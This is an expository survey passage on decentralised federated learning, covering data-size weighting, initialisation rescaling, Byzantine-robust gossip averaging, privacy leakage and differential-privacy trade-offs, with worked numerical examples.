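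Either the mean weighted by data size or the uniform mean can be the right target. Sun and Tao (2026), in *A Consistency Principle for Federated Learning*, point out that weights proportional to n_i, the number of examples learner i holds, give each example equal influence, while uniform weights give each learner equal influence. *Federated Learning for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Across Heterogeneous EEG Datasets* (2025) warns that weighting hospitals by data size can bias the model towards the largest ones. The choice matters less when all the data come from the same source. In *The Effect of Training Parameters and Mechanisms on Decentralized Federated Learning* (2021), learners with random samples of very different sizes from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, still reached 97% accuracy within 100 passes through the data.

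### Weighting by data size without a server

An obvious way to drop the server is to have each learner apply the same formula to its own neighbourhood. Badie-Modiri, Boldrini and colleagues (2024), in *Initialisation and Network Effects in Decentralised Federated Learning*, define decentralised federated averaging this way. If N_i is the number of examples that learner i and its neighbours hold together, the weights are

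w_ij = n_j/N_i.

Each row sums to one, so the learners agree, but their final weights are proportional to n_i N_i rather than to their shares of the data. Let π_i = n_i N_i. Then π_i w_ij = n_i n_j for every linked pair, and summing over learner j and its neighbours gives n_j N_j = π_j. So π is, up to scaling, the left eigenvector of W for eigenvalue 1.

| Learner | Examples, n_i | Examples in neighbourhood, N_i | Share of the data | Final weight |
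|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 400 | 0.500 | 0.545 |
| 2 | 100 | 500 | 0.167 | 0.227 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.167 | 0.136 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 0.167 | 0.091 |

The learners therefore agree on 0.545 × 12 = 6.55 instead of 6. Learners 2 and 4 have equally large datasets, but learner 2 gets 2.5 times the weight because it is next to the learner with the largest dataset. When all datasets are the same size, the formula gives the same bias as before, towards learners with many neighbours.

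Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *DeFTA*, try to correct the bias by dividing each learner's number of examples by the number of learners that receive its model. On the line with equal sizes, this helps a lot: the limit moves from 2.4 to 3.10, close to the mean of 3. But with the sizes in the table, the limit becomes 7.71, which is further from 6 than without the correction. (For both corrected limits, each learner is counted among its own receivers.) Their analysis treats dataset sizes and degrees as independent random numbers and approximates their averages, so it does not guarantee the right weights on any particular network.

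An exact repair is to average two quantities separately with a doubly stochastic W, the products n_i x_i and the sizes n_i, and then divide. With weights of 1/3, the line gives:

| Round | Products | Sizes | Ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,600, 0, 0, 0 | 300, 100, 100, 100 | 12, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 2,400, 1,200, 0, 0 | 233, 167, 100, 100 | 10.29, 7.20, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 2,000, 1,200, 400, 0 | 211, 167, 122, 100 | 9.47, 7.20, 3.27, 0 |
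| 3 | 1,733, 1,200, 533, 133 | 196, 167, 130, 107 | 8.83, 7.20, 4.11, 1.24 |
| Limit | 900 each | 150 each | 6 each |

The extra traffic is one number per message. Push-sum can do the same over one-way links if each learner's starting weight is n_i.

### Data sizes during training

When the learners train between rounds, each one also has to multiply its gradient by n_i before adding the step to its product. Once the averaged sizes have all reached 150, every learner divides by the same number, so only the weighted gradients still reflect the data sizes. In effect, learner 1 multiplies its gradient by 300/150 = 2 and the others multiply theirs by 100/150 = 2/3.

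Scaling the gradients is one of two methods that Liu, Kong and colleagues (2025) compare in *Row-Stochastic Matrices Can Provably Outperform Doubly Stochastic Matrices in Decentralized Learning*. The other leaves the gradients alone and uses a row-stochastic W whose final weights are the data shares. A modified Metropolis rule produces such a table:

w_ij = (1 − ε) min(1/d_i, n_j/(n_i d_j)).

Here d_i is learner i's degree, and ε is a number between 0 and 1 that makes every learner keep some weight on its own value. Each learner needs only its neighbours' degrees and data sizes. On the line, leaving out ε, learner 1 gives learner 2 a weight of 1/6, and the other weights between neighbours are 1/2. The values (12, 0, 0, 0) become (10, 6, 0, 0), and their data-weighted mean is still 10/2 + 6/6 = 6.

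Both methods lead to the same weighted objective but can differ in speed. Liu and colleagues weight disagreement by data size because disagreement slows training in this weighted form. Under this measure, the doubly stochastic table can be less effective in a single round than would be expected from its contraction factor, by a factor of up to the square root of the ratio of the largest data size to the smallest. For the line, this is √3, or about 1.73. The row-stochastic table has no such penalty, so it can train faster even if its spectral gap is smaller.

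How much the gap shrinks depends on where the data are. On the line, the row-stochastic table has a contraction factor of 0.82, compared with 0.71 for the same rule with equal sizes. If learner 2, which has two neighbours, holds the 300 examples instead, the factor falls to 0.73. This fits the advice of Liu and colleagues to give each learner links in proportion to its weight.

### Starting models drawn independently

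A neural network's parameters start as random numbers, and designers choose the spread of these numbers so that signals neither grow nor fade as they pass from layer to layer. Badie-Modiri and colleagues study what happens when each learner draws its own starting numbers and then starts averaging with its neighbours.

Averaging multiplies the standard deviation of independent starting numbers by √(Σ_i π_i²), as it does with the noise in a group's opinion. This factor is 1/√n if the final weights are equal. A small factor is good for reducing noise, but here it means that the parameters have shrunk. With plain averaging, they shrink to 51% of their original spread on the line of four, 34% in a star of 100 and 10% in a ring of 100.

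The shrinkage compounds with each layer. Suppose 64 learners average their models over a complete graph, and every parameter shrinks to about an eighth of its intended size. In a simple network whose layers only multiply their inputs by weights and set negative results to zero, the signal is 8 times too weak after one layer and 512 times too weak after three. The gradients also become very small, so training makes little progress at first.

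In experiments by Badie-Modiri and colleagues, the test loss stayed almost flat for a number of rounds that grew roughly as n^0.4 to n, depending on the setting, where n is the number of learners. Doubling the number of learners therefore lengthened the delay by about 30% to 100%. They saw this with handwritten digits on complete graphs, with photographs on random networks of four neighbours per learner, and on networks with a few highly connected hubs.

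Their remedy is to multiply the starting parameters by 1/√(Σ_i π_i²), so that averaging shrinks them to the right size. They calculate the π_i from the learners' centralities, which measure how often a random walker visits each learner. The factor is √n when all learners are equally central, as in a ring, and smaller in networks with hubs. It is about 2.9 for the star of 100 learners and 10 for the ring.

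Rescaling removed the long plateau, and the final test loss came close to that of one model trained on all the data. Learners that substantially over- or underestimated the size of the network, and so used an inexact factor, still did much better than without rescaling. In another test with 64 learners, rescaling still helped when only a small fraction of the links or learners was active in each round.

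Rescaling cannot remove the time the learners need to bring their different models together. Badie-Modiri and colleagues find that, in the early rounds, averaging changes the parameters by several orders of magnitude more than training does. This phase lasts about as long as a random walk on the network takes to become nearly independent of its starting point. With n learners, that time grows like log n on random networks with a fixed number of neighbours per learner, and like n² on a ring.

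A shared starting model avoids both delays. The learners begin in agreement, and averaging identical models leaves them unchanged, so their weights don't shrink. In *When Topology Betrays Privacy*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe identical starting weights as standard practice in federated learning.

Learners can agree on a starting model without a coordinator and with very little communication, although Badie-Modiri and colleagues argue that a very large network cannot assume such agreement. Each learner can draw a random seed, the number that determines a random number generator's output, and repeatedly adopt the lowest seed among its own and its neighbours'. After as many rounds as the network's diameter, all the learners have the same seed and can generate the same model. A learner that joins later can copy a neighbour's current model. Rescaling is therefore mainly a fallback for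 networks whose learners cannot share a seed or a model in this way.

### Learners that send false values

A stuck learner draws all the others to its value, as learner 4 did earlier, and a malicious one can choose that value. If learner 4 sends 1,000 in every round, the other three end up at 1,000. Researchers call a learner Byzantine if it can behave in any way, including sending different values to different neighbours or working with other Byzantine learners.

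The natural target is now the mean of the honest learners' values. When learner 4 is the attacker on the line, this mean is (12 + 0 + 0)/3 = 4.

No method can guarantee this result. An attacker can follow every step of the procedure correctly but start from a false value, so its messages are indistinguishable from those of an honest learner with unusual data. Any rule that discounts a false value of 12 will therefore also discount a genuine 12. Robust rules limit how far any learner can move the result, which introduces an error in the mean even when nobody attacks.

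Trimming is the simplest such rule. Each learner discards the highest and lowest values it receives and averages the rest with its own. On the line, no learner has more than two neighbours, so none has any received values left to average. The attacker therefore has no effect, but learner 1's value of 12 has no effect on the others either. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, note that trimming requires dense links and an honest majority among every honest learner's neighbours. *Reputation-Based Byzantine-Resilient Vector Consensus without Prespecified Fault Bounds* (2026) proposes a rule that works when the number of attackers is unknown, but also assumes such a majority. A learner with one or two neighbours has a strict honest majority only if all of them are honest.

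In 2013, LeBlanc and colleagues introduced r-robustness, which makes the need for links more precise. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) defines a graph as r-robust if, for any two groups with no member in common, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside that group. If every learner ignores up to k neighbours, an r-robust graph is still (r − k)-robust. Discarding one high and one low value means ignoring two neighbours, so the graph must be 3-robust for at least one of any two groups to keep receiving outside information. A complete graph, in which every learner is linked to every other, is only 2-robust with four learners but 3-robust with five.

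### Clipping

ClippedGossip, the method of He and colleagues, keeps every neighbour's value but limits how far it can pull. Learner i computes

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + Σ_j w_ij clip(x_j(t) − x_i(t), τ_i),

where clip(z, τ) leaves z unchanged if its length is at most τ and otherwise shortens it to length τ. With a weight of 1/3 and τ = 3, a neighbour can move a learner by at most 1 per round, whether it sends 10 or 1,000.

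Choosing τ is difficult. If it never shrinks, an attacker can keep pulling by the same amount forever. If it shrinks quickly, honest learners cannot pass on enough of their own values to agree. On the line, suppose all learners use weights of 1/3 and share a threshold that may change between rounds. Let C be the total amount that clipping allows any neighbour to move a learner over the whole run. Learner 4 always sends a huge negative number, so learner 3 loses C in total. The three honest values then add up to 12 − C, and if they agree, it is on 4 − C/3. To get there, learner 1 has to come down by 8 + C/3, but clipping allows it to move by at most C. So C must be at least 12, and the honest learners can only agree on 0 or less, which means the attacker has cancelled learner 1's whole contribution.

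Results are better on well-connected networks. Let γ be the spectral gap of the honest learners' network after removing the attackers, and let δ be the largest total weight that any honest learner gives to attackers. If D is the root mean square distance of the honest models from their mean, He and colleagues prove that with a suitable τ, one round has these effects:

- The distance of the models from the old honest mean falls to at most (1 − γ + c√δ)D, where c is a constant.
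- The honest mean itself moves by at most c√δ D.

The models are therefore certain to get closer to the mean only if γ is larger than c√δ. In training, the remaining error is of order δζ²/γ², where ζ² measures how much the honest learners' gradients differ. On a ring or line, γ shrinks as 1/n², so doubling the number of learners multiplies this bound by about 16. The number of attackers does not appear in the bound, and one attacker linked to everybody can do more harm than many attackers with a few weak links.

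In He and colleagues' simulations of attacks, the error with clipping grew almost in proportion to δ/γ². Trimming and taking the median both gave large errors even with few attackers and a well-connected network. The comparison is somewhat biased towards clipping because, as *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) points out, the threshold in the theory depends on the distances between honest models, and a learner does not know which of its neighbours are honest.

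### How many attackers a network can tolerate

Sparse networks have a weakness that no rule can fix. The proof, by He and colleagues, uses two large groups of learners, A and B, with each learner linked to all the others in its group. A single link joins the two groups, and an attacker has one link to each group. Every learner in A starts with 0.

| | Values in group B | Values the attacker pretends to relay | True mean |
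|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 0 | 1, from an invented group | 0 |
| Second case | 1 | 0, from an invented group | 0.5 |

In both cases, group A seems to have links to one group that holds 0 and another that holds 1. If group A cannot tell which group is real, it must give the same answer in both cases, and that answer is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. The attacker has only two links, and their share of the total shrinks toward zero as the groups grow.

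Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, find the point at which robust averaging breaks down. They give each link a weight and let b be the largest total weight of the links between any one honest learner and attackers. If 2b is greater than λ₂, the algebraic connectivity of the honest learners' network, no rule can guarantee an improvement on every network with those values of b and λ₂. In a complete graph with 100 honest learners and link weights of 1, λ₂ is 100, so the limit is 50 attackers, or a third of all 150 members, which agrees with the classical limit for complete graphs.

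On sparse networks the limit is much stricter. The honest part of the line, 1–2–3, has λ₂ = 1, while b is 1 because learner 3 has one link to the attacker, so the line is past the breakdown point. The earlier expander with four neighbours per learner averages quickly at any size, but its λ₂ can be as low as 0.54, which is too small to guarantee protection against even one attacker per neighbourhood. If the honest learners form a Ramanujan graph, each needs at least seven honest neighbours to guarantee that the graph's λ₂ exceeds 2.

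The practical rule proposed by Gaucher and colleagues requires 4b to be at most λ₂, a factor-of-two margin. Each learner applies a robust sum to its differences from its neighbours, instead of taking a robust average of their models. This matters on a sparse network, where the neighbours' average is a biased estimate of the overall mean even if all of them are honest.

A single round of this method reduces the total error, but repeated rounds can do harm because each one gives attackers another chance to shift the mean. If 4b is a tenth of λ₂, and λ₂ is a tenth of the largest eigenvalue of the honest learners' Laplacian, the bound allows the squared distance between the final agreed value and the true mean to reach 4.9 times the initial variance. The honest learners could then agree perfectly on a value farther from the true mean than most of their starting values. *Decentralized Ranking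 Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) finds the same conflict in a method for combining rankings, where disagreement fades from round to round while the attackers' influence grows.

### Medians, trust scores and gradient tracking

Some rules aim for a value other than the mean. *Giskard* (2026) computes an approximate median by repeatedly counting how many learners hold a value below some trial number. It tolerates attackers if they are fewer than half of the members. If f of n members are attackers, the result lies between the honest values ranked ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 − f and ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 from the lowest, apart from a small rounding error. Suppose an attacker joins four honest learners who hold 12, 0, 0 and 0. The result must lie between the second- and third-lowest honest values, so it is 0 whatever the attacker sends, while the honest mean is 3. The median is safe here because it ignores the one honest learner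 whose value differs from the others.

Zhou and colleagues have each learner test whether its neighbours' models help with its own data, and gradually stop using those that do not. They report good results even when 66% of the learners are malicious. This does not contradict the one-third limit, because each learner aims only to improve its own model and does not need to agree with the rest. Such tests also favour neighbours with similar data, so an honest hospital with a different scanner may look much like an attacker. He and colleagues argue that an earlier method of this kind works only if all learners draw on the same data.

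Robust rules can also interfere with training methods that depend on preserving a total. Gradient tracking needs doubly stochastic weights or a substitute for them, and trimming generally breaks this condition because one learner may discard a message while its neighbour keeps the reply. *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (2026) combines clipping with randomly dropping suspicious links so that the weights stay doubly stochastic. On MNIST, the method was up to 4.3 percentage points more accurate than trimming under attacks designed to evade detection.

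### What exchanged models reveal

Learners that follow the protocol may still try to learn about their neighbours' data from the messages they receive. On the line, learner 1's first message to learner 2 is its starting value. In training, a message contains a model that depends on the sender's data, so neighbours may be able to infer whether a particular record was in that data, or even reconstruct some records. The risk is greatest when an update comes from only a few examples. A shared starting model makes the first round especially revealing, because anyone who sees a learner's model can subtract the starting model to get that learner's update.

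Secure aggregation uses cryptography to let a learner receive only the weighted sum of its neighbourhood's models. A central server can use it to sum a large group's models, which hides each one among many. But on a sparse network, every sum contains only a few models. Learner 4 on the line would receive the sum of its own model and learner 3's, so if it knew the weights, it could subtract its own part and recover learner 3's model exactly.

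Yu and colleagues show that larger neighbourhoods are not necessarily safe either. Learners that follow the protocol but secretly share what they receive have several sums, each over a somewhat different set of neighbours. These differences can be enough to separate the individual contributions, even if the weights are secret. In tests with images, tables and text on sparse networks, Yu and colleagues recovered individual updates this way and reconstructed training data from them. The attack needs colluding neighbours and exact sums, so it does not apply to every network, but it shows that a method that is secure with a server may not stay secure when each neighbourhood uses it separately.

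Researchers still disagree about whether decentralised training is more or less private overall. Sha and colleagues argue that it has an advantage because nobody has to trust a single server. Their method also limits exposure by sending partial messages to only some of the neighbours in each round. They analyse how much this hinders a passive observer who sees part of the traffic. This protection is narrower than what added noise can provide.

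Secure aggregation also conflicts with robust averaging. A learner has to see each neighbour's model to clip or trim it, and secure aggregation is meant to prevent that. *Giskard* is one attempt to combine the two, using cryptographic proofs that each member's answer to a count is a valid yes or no.

### What added noise costs

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record. Take two collections of data, D and D′, that differ in one record, and any set O of possible messages. A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

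Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

If ε is 1, the presence of one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 2.7, apart from the small allowance δ. The limit rises to 55 for ε = 4 and about 3,000 for ε = 8. Learners meet the condition by limiting how much each record can affect a gradient and then adding random noise.

Averaging cancels part of this noise, but the learners have to add new noise in every training step.

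Fan, Luo and Zhang (2026), in *Private Decentralized Optimization with Noise Reduction and Bias Correction*, reduce the noise by using changes in the gradient. In each step, a learner computes the gradients of the same records at its current and previous models. If the model has barely moved, the two gradients are almost equal, so one record has little effect on their difference and less noise is needed to hide that effect. The method, PRDO, also uses Exact Diffusion to correct the bias that arises when learners have different data. With Exact Diffusion, each message contains one vector instead of the two needed for gradient tracking.

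They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with ten learners in a ring, each with different data, and set δ to 10⁻⁵. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly.

| Method, with added noise | ε = 4 | ε = 6 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised SGD | 47.83 | 48.69 | 49.00 |
| Exact Diffusion | 52.96 | 54.08 | 54.19 |
| PRDO | 53.37 | 54.28 | 54.42 |

Correcting the bias raises accuracy by about five points, while doubling ε from 4 to 8 adds only about one. PRDO's noise reduction adds less than half a point more. The comparison has no run without noise, so it does not show how much accuracy is lost to privacy in total. Still, accuracy near 54% is far below the 90% or more that learners reached on the same images in earlier experiments, which used other networks and more similar data.

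In the convergence bound by Fan and colleagues, the error from privacy noise is proportional to 1/ε² and to the number of parameters, and inversely proportional to the number of learners. Strengthening the privacy guarantee by halving ε therefore quadruples this part of the error. The bound holds only for ε up to 1, which is much stricter than in the experiments, and it assumes that no record's gradient exceeds the size limit the method imposes.

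### Evidence from real networks

Bourgerie and colleagues list uses for decentralised training on phones, vehicles, mobile base stations and household devices, and among hospitals and financial companies that cannot share their records. Most of these uses are proposals, and measured results from a working network of independent owners without any server are hard to find.

The strongest measurements come from the ImageNet servers and the machines on ordinary Ethernet. In each network, a single operator chose the links, supplied the data and trusted every machine. *Agora* works over the open internet, where none of this is certain, but one company's machines do the averaging.

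Methods for choosing the links are also still at the benchmark stage. *AirPlan* (Attaluri, Díaz-Redondo and Fernández-Veiga, 2026) chooses links for radio devices that transmit at the same moment, so that their signals add up in the air and a receiver gets the sum directly. It estimates the total communication load of each candidate graph by multiplying the number of rounds, assumed to be inversely proportional to λ₂, by the traffic per round and a factor for poor reception. It picks the graph with the lowest load that should reach a given accuracy, and can change the links during training if the models drift too far apart.

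In tests with 10 to 100 learners, three image datasets and various levels of radio noise, *AirPlan* chose the best of five types of graph in 91.4% of cases. Gathering the information for this choice added less than 1.8% to the resources used in training. Rings needed too many rounds and complete graphs too much traffic. Clustered networks and those with mostly local links plus a few shortcuts gave the best compromise. The estimate of the resources needed leaves out attackers and privacy, which could both favour more links than speed alone requires.
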